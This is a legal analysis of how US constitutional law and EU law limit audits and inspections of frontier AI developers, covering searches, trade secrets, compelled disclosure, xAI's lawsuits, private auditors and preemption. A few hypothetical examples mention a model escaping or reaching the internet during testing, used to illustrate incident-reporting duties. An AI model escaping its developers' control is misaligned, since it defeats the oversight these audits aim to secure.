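3. The developer has a short period, perhaps ten days, to comply or object.
4. A judge, or another official independent of the investigators, decides whether the demand is lawful, relevant and not unreasonably burdensome.
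5. Penalties begin only if the developer disobeys that decision.

The agency doesn't have to prove that the developer did anything wrong. For business records, courts have long required only that a demand be relevant, specific and limited in scope. Most companies would probably comply without a hearing, as most hotels and workshops do.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily fines, a developer that waited 30 days for a ruling and lost could owe up to $30 million per violation. That risk might deter it from objecting even to an unreasonable demand. The fine should therefore stop building up while a judge considers a good-faith objection. Developers could use this pause to delay, but a strict deadline for the ruling would limit the delay.

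The Fourth Amendment may still apply when private auditors carry out the audit. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. A developer could argue that the same reasoning covers a licensed auditor that the law obliges it to admit. The government would reply that public companies have submitted to compulsory audits of their accounts for decades, and that a developer agrees the terms with an auditor it has chosen. That reply is stronger under the FRONTIER Act, where the developer hires the auditor, than under a scheme like California's AB 1, where the state would assign one. Giving the developer a quick hearing on disputed access would protect either scheme with little added burden.

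Requiring companies to keep records raises fewer constitutional problems than requiring them to hand those records over. The hotel owners in *Patel* did not challenge the rule that they keep a register, and the Court left that rule in place. Congress could therefore require developers to keep test logs before deciding who may read them.

### When disclosure takes a trade secret

A warrant or a hearing determines whether the government may see information, but not what it may do with that information afterwards. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's mix of training data or its method for making a model refuse dangerous requests might qualify.

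In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data in order to register pesticides, and the law let the agency publish much of it and use it when considering rivals' applications. Whether this took Monsanto's property depended on what the law had promised when the company handed the data over:

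- **Before October 1972**, the law promised no secrecy. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the agency would keep the data to itself, so there was no taking.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed protection. Publishing that data, or using it for a rival's benefit, could be a taking.
- **After September 1978**, the law told companies in advance how the agency would use and disclose their data. Monsanto could accept those terms in exchange for registration or keep its data and not register, so there was no taking.

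This makes a promise of secrecy in an AI audit law hard to withdraw. Suppose a 2027 statute promises that officials will keep developers' test methods confidential, and Congress decides in 2030 to publish them. Developers would have a good claim to compensation for methods they submitted under that promise, but a much weaker one for methods they submitted after the change. Under *Monsanto*, a company that can sue the federal government for compensation usually can't stop the disclosure, so Congress could publish a secret if it was willing to pay.

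But advance notice isn't always enough. Massachusetts required cigarette makers to report the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, and let the state publish the lists if doing so "could reduce" risks to health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit held that this would be an unconstitutional taking. The companies had kept their recipes secret for decades, publication would have destroyed the secrets, and the "could reduce" standard was very easy for the state to meet. The court did not accept that permission to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts was a fair exchange for the recipes.

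An AI developer would cite *Reilly* and compare its training data to a recipe. A state would reply with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards. On that reading, a state has more freedom to demand the results of a test for weapons capabilities than the proportions of news articles and computer code in the training data. It would be sensible for audit laws to follow this distinction, because people outside the company mostly need to know how dangerous a model is, and they can learn that without learning how to build it.

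Disclosure to a regulator under a duty of secrecy is much safer than publication. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it, and they gain nothing if three officials read a description of a training method in a secure room. For years, cigarette makers gave the federal government a combined list of ingredients in confidence. Federal employees who leak trade secrets face criminal penalties.

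A private auditor poses a larger risk because its next client may be a rival of the current one. The law should therefore hold the auditor to the same duty of secrecy as an official and bar it from using one client's secrets in work for another. California's SB 53 avoids part of the problem by letting developers leave trade secrets out of what they publish, which *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls a "safety valve".

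### Three levels of review for compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech. Judges examine such laws at one of three levels, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) set out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*:

| Level | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that tell a speaker what to say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
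| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review (1985) | Compelled commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and usually survive *Zauderer* review, so the level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. The level depends on whether the disclosure is commercial speech (roughly, speech connected with a sale) and, if it is, whether the facts are uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer*, the most lenient test.

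Both questions have become harder to predict since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring notices at crisis pregnancy centres and said that abortion was anything but "uncontroversial". The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, later upheld a city's requirement to warn about radiation from mobile phones. But it rejected mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Those rulings could make laws about catastrophic AI risk harder to defend, because experts disagree at least as much about that risk.

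### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The leading constitutional test of an AI law concerns a much milder duty than an audit. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data sets' owners and size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them and whether it used synthetic data. Unlike the frontier laws, AB 2013 has no size threshold.

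Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop California from enforcing its training data disclosure law against the company during the case. xAI said the law would expose "fiercely protected" trade secrets without compensation, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It also argued that the law compelled its speech and was too vague to follow.

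On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. On the speech claim, the judge reasoned in three steps:

1. The summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people to choose between models on the market. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, may wish to know whether a model's training included medical data. xAI had argued that California really wanted to influence its models' views, but the language it relied on came from a labour group that supported the bill, not from the statute.
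2. Intermediate scrutiny was the better fit. The judge was inclined to think the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.
3. On the evidence so far, xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could make use of the information.

The trade-secret claim also failed at this stage. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the judge criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI's case is also weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, and xAI had posted one itself. If California accepts summaries that broad, it's hard to see which secret the law would destroy. On vagueness, the judge thought "high-level summary"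 was clear enough given the detailed list of topics that followed it.

California won, but the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its free speech claim, once the parties had produced evidence about how useful the summaries are and whether the law requires more than it needs to.

### The appeal and the arguments on each side

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The trial court has paused its own proceedings, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so it may not finally settle whether the law is constitutional, but the judges' reasoning will guide other courts.

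xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a sale, and that a summary of training data proposes nothing. It has no economic reason to make the disclosure and would rather not. It also distinguishes a duty to inform the public from a duty to report to an agency, and argues that *Zauderer* applies only to laws against misleading advertising. On secrecy, it says that even a partial list of sources would tell rivals what data to collect.

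California replies that the summaries are plain facts about a product that help buyers compare models and judge where they might be biased or weak. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting the state with a coalition of scholars and other groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. It points out that nobody would need a disclosure law if companies wanted to disclose. Drug makers have no commercial reason to advertise side effects, but courts still treat drug labels as commercial speech.

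California has the stronger argument about *Zauderer*. In the phone radiation case, the Ninth Circuit held that the lenient test can apply even when a law is not aimed at deception, and several other appeals courts agree. Judge Bernal's preference for the stricter test is hard to reconcile with those rulings. However, comparing training data to ingredients weakens California's position, because *Reilly* protected a list of ingredients. xAI made that comparison when arguing about trade secrets.

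xAI's strongest point is about limits. The twelve topics are not exhaustive, and at the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law also asks how each data set serves the system's "intended purpose", which calls for a little more than bare fact. A closed list of factual questions would have given xAI much less to attack.

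Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the public disclosures required by SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. California's supporters think such a ruling is unlikely, and although they have an interest in saying so, existing precedents mostly support them. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that also supports the state, even though the institute exists to defend free speech. The brief argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate product information.

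### What this means for three audit duties

**Giving an auditor access** involves little speech, because a developer that opens its logs or lets an auditor test its weights expresses no view. The main limits on access are the Fourth Amendment and trade-secret law, so even a sweeping victory for xAI would not affect most of an audit.

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act could make a developer post an audit report containing an outsider's criticism on its own website. The developer might object that the government can't make it repeat an opinion it disputes. The government could avoid this objection by publishing the report itself, but it would still have to protect trade secrets.

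Requiring **reporting to an agency** is fairly safe constitutionally when the report contains facts. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report pricing information to the state, which publishes what isn't a trade secret. A rule requiring AI developers to report when a model escaped, what it reached and when staff noticed would be similar. The *Stolfi* ruling may not be final, since an application to the Supreme Court for a stay was pending in July 2026.

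A reporting requirement may violate the First Amendment even if the government keeps the reports confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. Companies had to give the assessments to the state's attorney general on request, and the state had to keep them confidential. The court still applied strict scrutiny, because the law made businesses "opine on" the risk of children seeing harmful content. The FRONTIER Act and the three state laws also require developers to send the government risk assessments, so they could face a similar challenge.

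Deciding what content harms children requires judging other people's speech, and the court was plainly worried about censorship. Testing whether a model can break into a power company's network requires no such judgement, so an audit law would be easier to defend if it covered only dangers of that kind and not vaguer ones such as misinformation.

**Publishing a risk assessment** is the most vulnerable of the three duties to a First Amendment challenge. A developer would argue that whether its model poses a "catastrophic risk" is a matter of opinion on a disputed subject, and that the state has forced it to discuss its product in alarming terms that the state chose. It could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled for a social media company that objected to reporting how it moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

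The states would reply that their laws let each developer write its own framework, choose its own thresholds and reach its own conclusions. *X Corp.* supports this argument, because the court accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech and objected to making the company explain its opinions in categories the state had chosen. Customers also have an interest in whether a model they rely on has passed its safety tests.

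This reply works well for a published framework and for a factual account of tests and safeguards. It is weaker for a compulsory judgment about catastrophic risk, and weaker still for a model that the company uses only internally. No customer is deciding whether to buy that model, so its connection to commercial speech is weak. A state that wants the public to know about such models would do better to collect the facts confidentially and publish its own summary.

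Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, tie the disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. An audit regime can follow this advice and still include judgements about risk, because the developer can supply the test results and the auditor or the agency can interpret them.

### Audit powers, from the safest to the most exposed

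| Power | Main objection | Strength | Drafting choice that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a product that is open to the public | Search | Very weak | Use an ordinary account |
| Requiring developers to keep logs | Search | Weak | List the records and the period |
| Demanding documents or logs | Search | Weak, if the developer can object first | A hearing before any penalty |
| Entering premises with an administrative warrant | Search | Weak | Choose sites under a neutral, published plan |
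| Requiring factual incident reports to an agency | Compelled speech | Weak | Ask what happened, when, and what the developer did |
| Giving an auditor access to weights or code | Search; trade secrets | Moderate | A hearing, a secure room and a duty of secrecy |
| Requiring confidential risk assessments | Compelled speech | Moderate | Limit them to physical and cyber dangers, and let developers use their own words |
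| Making the developer publish a verdict on risk | Compelled speech | Fairly strong | Have developers publish facts and the agency publish the verdict |
| Publishing trade secrets | Taking of property | Strong | Allow redactions, or give clear notice and pay compensation |
| Entering without a warrant for routine checks | Search | Strong | Get a warrant without notice, and keep an exception for emergencies |
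| Making consent to such entry a condition of a licence | Search; unconstitutional condition | Strong | Limit the condition to an inspection before the licence is granted |

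## Delegation and the division between federal and state power in the United States

A court can still strike down an audit rule that respects developers' constitutional rights if Congress never gave the agency the power to write it. Congress also has to prevent private auditors from making final decisions and settle which audit laws the states may keep.

### When the statute is silent

Some Atlantic herring boats had to carry observers who monitored their fishing. A federal statute allowed the regulator to require observers. It made certain other fleets pay for them but did not specify who should pay on herring boats. The regulator decided that the boats' owners should pay, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, and the owners sued.

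For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about herring fishing. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough and consistent.

An AI regulator could easily have the same problem. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would make very large developers "retain" a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). If the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security wanted to copy Gujarat's reforms by assigning IVOs at random and paying them from a common pool, a developer could argue that "retain" means hiring an IVO of its own choice. A judge would not have to defer to the Under Secretary's interpretation, so Congress would need to write those reforms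 into the Act.

Agencies still have discretion where Congress expressly grants it. The bill does this for "substantial modification" by requiring the Under Secretary to write the criteria. It has no similar grant for "loss of control", which triggers a duty to report within 72 hours. If a model under test reached the internet for ten minutes before staff stopped it, a judge might have to decide whether that was a loss of control.

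### Major questions need clear authority

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had interpreted its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as permission to shift electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that the phrase was too vague to authorise such a large change to the energy market.

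Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, applied these cases to "approval regulation", under which a developer would need the government's permission to release a model. They have no doubt that such regulation would raise a major question, since private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency has the necessary power. The standards agency NIST, for example, can publish standards, but its statute does not authorize it to enforce them.

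An audit mandate gives an agency less power than a release licence would, so courts might be more lenient. But an agency could try to stretch its authority. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary set "minimum requirements" for developers' safety frameworks. If the Under Secretary used this power to forbid the release of any model that scores above a fixed level on a hacking test, a developer would have a strong case that Congress had not authorised a general ban. The bill mostly treats a framework as a document explaining the thresholds the developer has chosen, and it gives the power to suspend models to the Secretary of Commerce, for emergencies.

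The developer would even have a reasonable argument against a milder rule requiring particular safeguards. If the argument succeeded, the federal minimums could do little to stop developers from writing lax frameworks and then passing their compliance audits.

Mark and Scher don't think Congress must list every policy it wants, but the statute must make clear that the policy is within the agency's power. For an audit regime, Congress should settle at least these points:

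- which developers need an audit, and whether the agency can change the thresholds;
- what evidence auditors can demand, including weights, logs and interviews;
- whether the agency can set a level of acceptable risk or only the contents of a document;
- who assigns and pays the auditor;
- whether the agency can order a repair, restrict access to a model or stop its release;
- which terms the agency can define.

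The FRONTIER Act's emergency power meets this test well because it expressly lets the Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Act's power over frameworks is much less clear.

### How long it takes to write a rule

Even with clear authority, an agency can be slow to use it. Mark and Scher consider rulemaking procedure the largest obstacle to approval regulation. A significant rule normally goes through these stages:

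1. The White House budget office reviews the proposal for up to 90 days.
2. The public comments for 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for complex rules.
3. The agency responds to the comments and drafts the final rule, with no fixed limit.
4. The budget office reviews the final rule for up to 90 days.

If the comment period lasts 60 days, the stages with time limits could take 240 days, but the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its three main sets of rules. Reviews can finish early, and Mark and Scher argue that a short statutory deadline can implicitly exempt a rule from the usual review. The bill expressly keeps the normal public comment procedure, however.

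The Paperwork Reduction Act could add delay. An agency generally needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher estimate that getting approval takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 because their total omits OMB's final 60-day review. The requirement might apply even if there are fewer than ten frontier developers, since OMB's regulations treat a reporting duty in any generally applicable rule as covering ten or more.

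Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. That makes sense for test benchmarks, which could be obsolete before the comment period closes. Rules on auditors' fees or independence are less urgent, and comments can catch mistakes in them. Courts can also strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or explained its decision badly, and an agency that rushes is more likely to do either.

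In emergencies, the "good cause" exception already lets agencies issue rules without first taking public comment. A federal appeals court accepted its use for 2003 rules on revoking pilots' certificates for security reasons, even though the agencies issued the rules more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Congress can also reduce the harm from delayed rules by having basic duties take effect without them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly compliance audit becomes mandatory a year after enactment, whether or not the Under Secretary has finished the rules. But the more demanding assessments by IVOs cannot begin until the licensing rules are ready.

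### How much power private auditors can hold

A 1935 law let large coal producers and miners' representatives agree on hours and wages that would bind the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests could conflict with those of the businesses they regulated. Congress then let private boards propose coal prices that a federal commission could approve, reject or change, and the Court upheld that arrangement in 1940.

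The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the companies' payments. The challengers argued that this gave the non-profit too much power. The Court disagreed by 6 votes to 3, because the FCC remained in control. It appoints the non-profit's board, can revise the estimates and hears appeals.

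The Court also kept its lenient test for delegation to agencies, which requires only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle". The FRONTIER Act's instruction to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk is hard to apply, but it would probably pass because the Court has upheld instructions as broad as regulating in the public interest.

The timing of government review matters too. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA, a private body that oversees stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could have destroyed the firm before the review was over.

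*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the president's control over the board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The board is a private non-profit by statute, but the parties agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC could remove board members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court held, 5 to 4, that this double protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection but let the board keep operating.

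The non-profit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues proposed would probably need similar government control if Congress gave it legal powers. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by having the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints and could presumably dismiss at will, oversee IVOs. The appointment is a smaller weakness, because the Constitution lets department heads appoint only "inferior" officers, who work under a superior's supervision, and the bill does not expressly let the Secretary overrule the Under Secretary's rules or licensing decisions. Adding that power would make the appointment easier to defend.

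### Which IVO decisions are exposed

| IVO's task | Effect on the developer | Who can overrule the IVO | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing test methods | None before licensing | Under Secretary | Low |
| Referring a danger or violation | None unless officials act | Secretary or an attorney general | Low |
| Judging the safeguards | Must publish the findings, with redactions | Nobody expressly, though the Under Secretary can order another assessment | Moderate |
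| Choosing how often to assess | More work and probably higher fees | Under Secretary, by regulation | Moderate |
| Demanding records and interviews | Up to $1 million a day for refusing | A court, if the government sues | Moderate |
| Specifying corrections | Depends on future rules | Unclear | High if corrections are automatically binding |

Most of an IVO's work is advisory, and it cannot fine a developer or block a release. The bill is most vulnerable to a delegation challenge where an IVO's decision takes effect before an official has considered it.

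In one section of the bill, an IVO "recommends" corrections, but in another, applicants for a licence must explain their procedure for "prescribing" them. The Under Secretary must also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If those rules made every IVO correction binding, a private company would be deciding a developer's legal duties, which comes close to what the Court rejected in *Carter Coal*. It would be much safer for the Under Secretary to hear the developer's objections and then order the correction.

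The bill also provides no way to appeal an IVO's finding to an official. Congress could let a developer ask the Under Secretary to review a finding or a demand for access within ten days, before publication or any penalty. The Under Secretary should be able to reject lenient findings as well as harsh ones.

The bill leaves technical standards to IVOs, a decision King praises. But if each IVO can decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, a developer can more easily argue that private firms are making the law. Detailed federal requirements for assessments would weaken this argument.

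### What Section 9 would displace

Congress can override state laws that regulate interstate commerce, and Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would override those on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office identifies the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the section's targets. As written, the section would also displace California's AB 1, which would assign auditors to developers.

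States would keep these powers:

- applying general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulating how businesses and other users deploy AI, including through consumer protection and civil rights law;
- protecting children from harm caused by AI;
- setting conditions for the AI that state governments buy or use.

New York City could therefore keep requiring employers to audit hiring software. A state could also refuse to buy a chatbot unless its developer had passed an independent audit. California's training-data law, which xAI has challenged on free speech grounds, would probably survive because its disclosures do not concern catastrophic risk.

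The preemption clause does not make clear whether states can require audits of smaller models. It protects developers of any AI model from state rules, but only on matters related to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model. If a developer trained a biology model with 10²⁵ operations that could help someone make a dangerous virus, the bill would not require an audit. A state probably still could, because the danger falls outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The developer might argue that Congress meant to displace the state's rule too, because Section 9 refers to "an AI model", not a frontier model. Congress could prevent this dispute by expressly limiting the clause to frontier models.

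The clause also has no delayed start date. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could immediately lose the power to make large developers publish safety frameworks, but the federal duty would not begin until 1 March 2028. Congress could avoid the gap by displacing each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect.

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and states would probably dispute what counts as "new". Illinois could argue that a law it passed in 2026 is not new, or that a duty matching the federal one adds nothing new. The sponsors clearly intend to displace existing laws, so the bill should name those laws.

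States might also object that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. The Supreme Court relied on that principle in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) when it struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting. But it distinguished that law from those that free private companies from state rules, such as the law that deregulated airlines. A court would probably put Section 9 in the latter category.

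ARI, an advocacy group, criticised the bill for displacing state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The whistleblower criticism is slightly too broad, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who knew only that the company had skipped a promised test would have no such channel.

### The three-year freeze and the bills' prospects

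The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft by the same lead sponsors, would instead block state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years unless Congress extended the freeze, according to DLA Piper. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, so states could still regulate models after release.

The draft covers more subjects than Section 9, which is limited to catastrophic risk but has no end date. A temporary freeze on state laws gives Congress a reason to revisit the issue. But the draft's audit rules would also expire after three years, and if the state laws revived then, developers would face two major rule changes in a short time. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

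The draft was never introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both houses, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts a sharp rise in both federal and state AI legislation. The sponsors could reintroduce the bill, but its preemption clause may well change.

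### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court on grounds including preemption and interstate commerce, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

The order cannot repeal a state law. To win on preemption, the government needs a federal statute, or a valid rule made under one, that conflicts with the state's law, and Congress has not passed a frontier audit statute. The order also asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI that would displace state laws. Like any other agency, the FCC would have to show that Congress had given it the power to do this, in this case power over AI developers, and *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine make that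 difficult.

The administration first went to court against state AI regulation in Colorado in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department also supported xAI's free speech challenge in August to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. On 4 September, a judge refused to block the law, partly because xAI had waited so long to sue, and the company has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Neither state law requires audits of frontier models.

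### Whether one state can regulate the whole country

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in areas such as hiring and housing. One of its claims matters for any state audit law. In its complaint, xAI (2026) argues that states are equal sovereigns, so one state may not directly regulate conduct that takes place entirely in another. The company is based in California and has no Colorado offices, as Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* notes. It objects that the law would apply to any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident.

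The states' best reply is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. Farmers argued that the ban controlled how they raised pigs elsewhere. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this effect alone did not invalidate the law. A company that sells in a state normally has to follow that state's rules, and California had not favoured its own farmers. The Court upheld the dismissal of the case by 5 votes to 4.

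xAI relies on a footnote in *Ross* about state laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. Suppose a Texas company uses xAI's Grok model to screen job applicants and one of them lives in Denver. If xAI had no Colorado customers, it could plausibly argue that Colorado was regulating a Texas transaction. The argument is much weaker when xAI offers Grok to people in Colorado, because it could stop doing so, just as a farmer could stop selling pork in California.

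No court has decided the claim. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the United States joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on 24 April. It argued that the law encouraged discrimination, so its intervention did not test the interstate commerce theory in the December order. Three days later a judge paused both the case and enforcement of the law. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), Colorado replaced the law on 14 May with a version that applies from 1 January 2027. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that in July the administration was still citing the repealed law in a proposal aimed at state AI rules.

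The pause also covers the replacement law. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. Colorado may not pursue violations that occur before the judge rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling. As of 16 November, the docket showed no request or ruling.

State laws on frontier AI are easier to defend when the developer offers its models in the state. Illinois would have more difficulty justifying an audit of a model that a California company uses only internally, especially if the company does no business in Illinois. If the company does sell other models there, Illinois could argue that the internal model might escape during testing and harm Illinois residents, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether that is a sufficient connection.

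Courts can also strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit that can check whether a company follows its own rules costs at least $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold in Illinois, a modest burden if the audit helps prevent a catastrophe. If all fifty states required their own audits, the cost would be at least $50 million, or 10% of revenue. States could spare developers most of that cost by accepting one another's audits.

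## Legal limits on inspection in the European Union

EU law has its own protections for developers facing inspection by the European Commission, which is not bound by the Fourth Amendment. Most of these protections come from competition cases, where companies have contested the Commission's searches and questions for more than forty years. They rest on general principles of EU law, so they also bind the Commission when it enforces the AI Act.

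Suppose the Commission suspects that a developer has switched off a model's cyberattack filter for some large customers, and asks for the source code and the weights.

### Business premises

In January 1987 Commission officials tried on three days to search the German chemical company Hoechst for evidence of a plastics cartel. Hoechst refused, arguing that the officials needed a judge's warrant. The Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ECU (the euro's predecessor) a day. A Frankfurt court first denied a warrant because it had seen no facts to support the suspicion, but it issued one at the end of March. The search began on 2 April, 72 days after the first attempt, and Hoechst owed 55,000 ECU in penalties.

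In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the right to the inviolability of the home did not protect companies, but it recognised a general protection against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. The Commission must state what it is investigating and why. Its officials can look for documents they could not identify in advance, but they need the national authorities' help to enter by force.

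The European Court of Human Rights later extended the protection of the home to some business premises, and the Court of Justice took account of this in *Roquette Frères SA v Directeur général de la concurrence* (2002). A national judge who authorises force must check that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion and that the force is proportionate. The judge can ask the Commission for a detailed explanation but not for the evidence in its file, partly because the file could identify informants, who in an AI case could include a company's whistleblower.

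The Commission doesn't need a warrant if the company lets its officials in. In the *Deutsche Bahn* case of 2015, the Court confirmed that the lack of prior judicial authorisation does not make an inspection unlawful, because a court can review it afterwards. But it annulled two follow-up inspections of the German railway company. According to JD Supra, officials on the first visit already knew about a second suspected infringement that their inspection decision didn't mention. The competition law blog Chilling Competition (2015) explains that officials can use evidence of another infringement if they find it by accident.

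The Commission also needs serious evidence before it inspects a company. In 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled part of an inspection decision against the tyre maker Michelin because the evidence did not support the whole period under investigation. It upheld a decision against Symrise in full, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU General Court Clarifies Scope of European Commission Dawn Raid Powers* (2025). If a court annuls an inspection decision, the Commission can't use what its inspectors found under that decision.

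The European Commission's competition officials can inspect a business without a warrant, but only if they suspect it of something. In the United States, an inspector usually needs a warrant but can get one without suspecting the business. It is less clear how much suspicion EU product law requires for a routine check, so random inspections of AI companies would be harder to justify legally.

The Commission's rules for general-purpose models do not let it enter premises, so the court cases on inspecting premises matter most for products such as chatbots and for national inspectors. For example, officials who entered an office to examine a chatbot's filter could not use the visit to search for unrelated copyright violations.

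### Admissions and legal advice

A company under investigation has only a limited right to silence. In *Orkem v Commission* and *Solvay v Commission* (both 1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company hand over documents and state facts, even incriminating ones, but cannot force it to give answers that might amount to admitting an infringement, because the Commission must prove the infringement. For example, the Court struck down a question asking Orkem for details of "every step or concerted measure" taken to support price rises. In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke v Commission* (2001), the General Court refused to recognise a broader right.

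Source code and weights already exist, so this right would not protect them. The Commission could also ask, "For which customers was the filter off on 1 September?" It could not require the developer to answer "Why did you fail to mitigate a systemic risk?", because by answering, the developer would admit that it had failed. Officials can usually avoid this problem by asking what happened and drawing the legal conclusion themselves.

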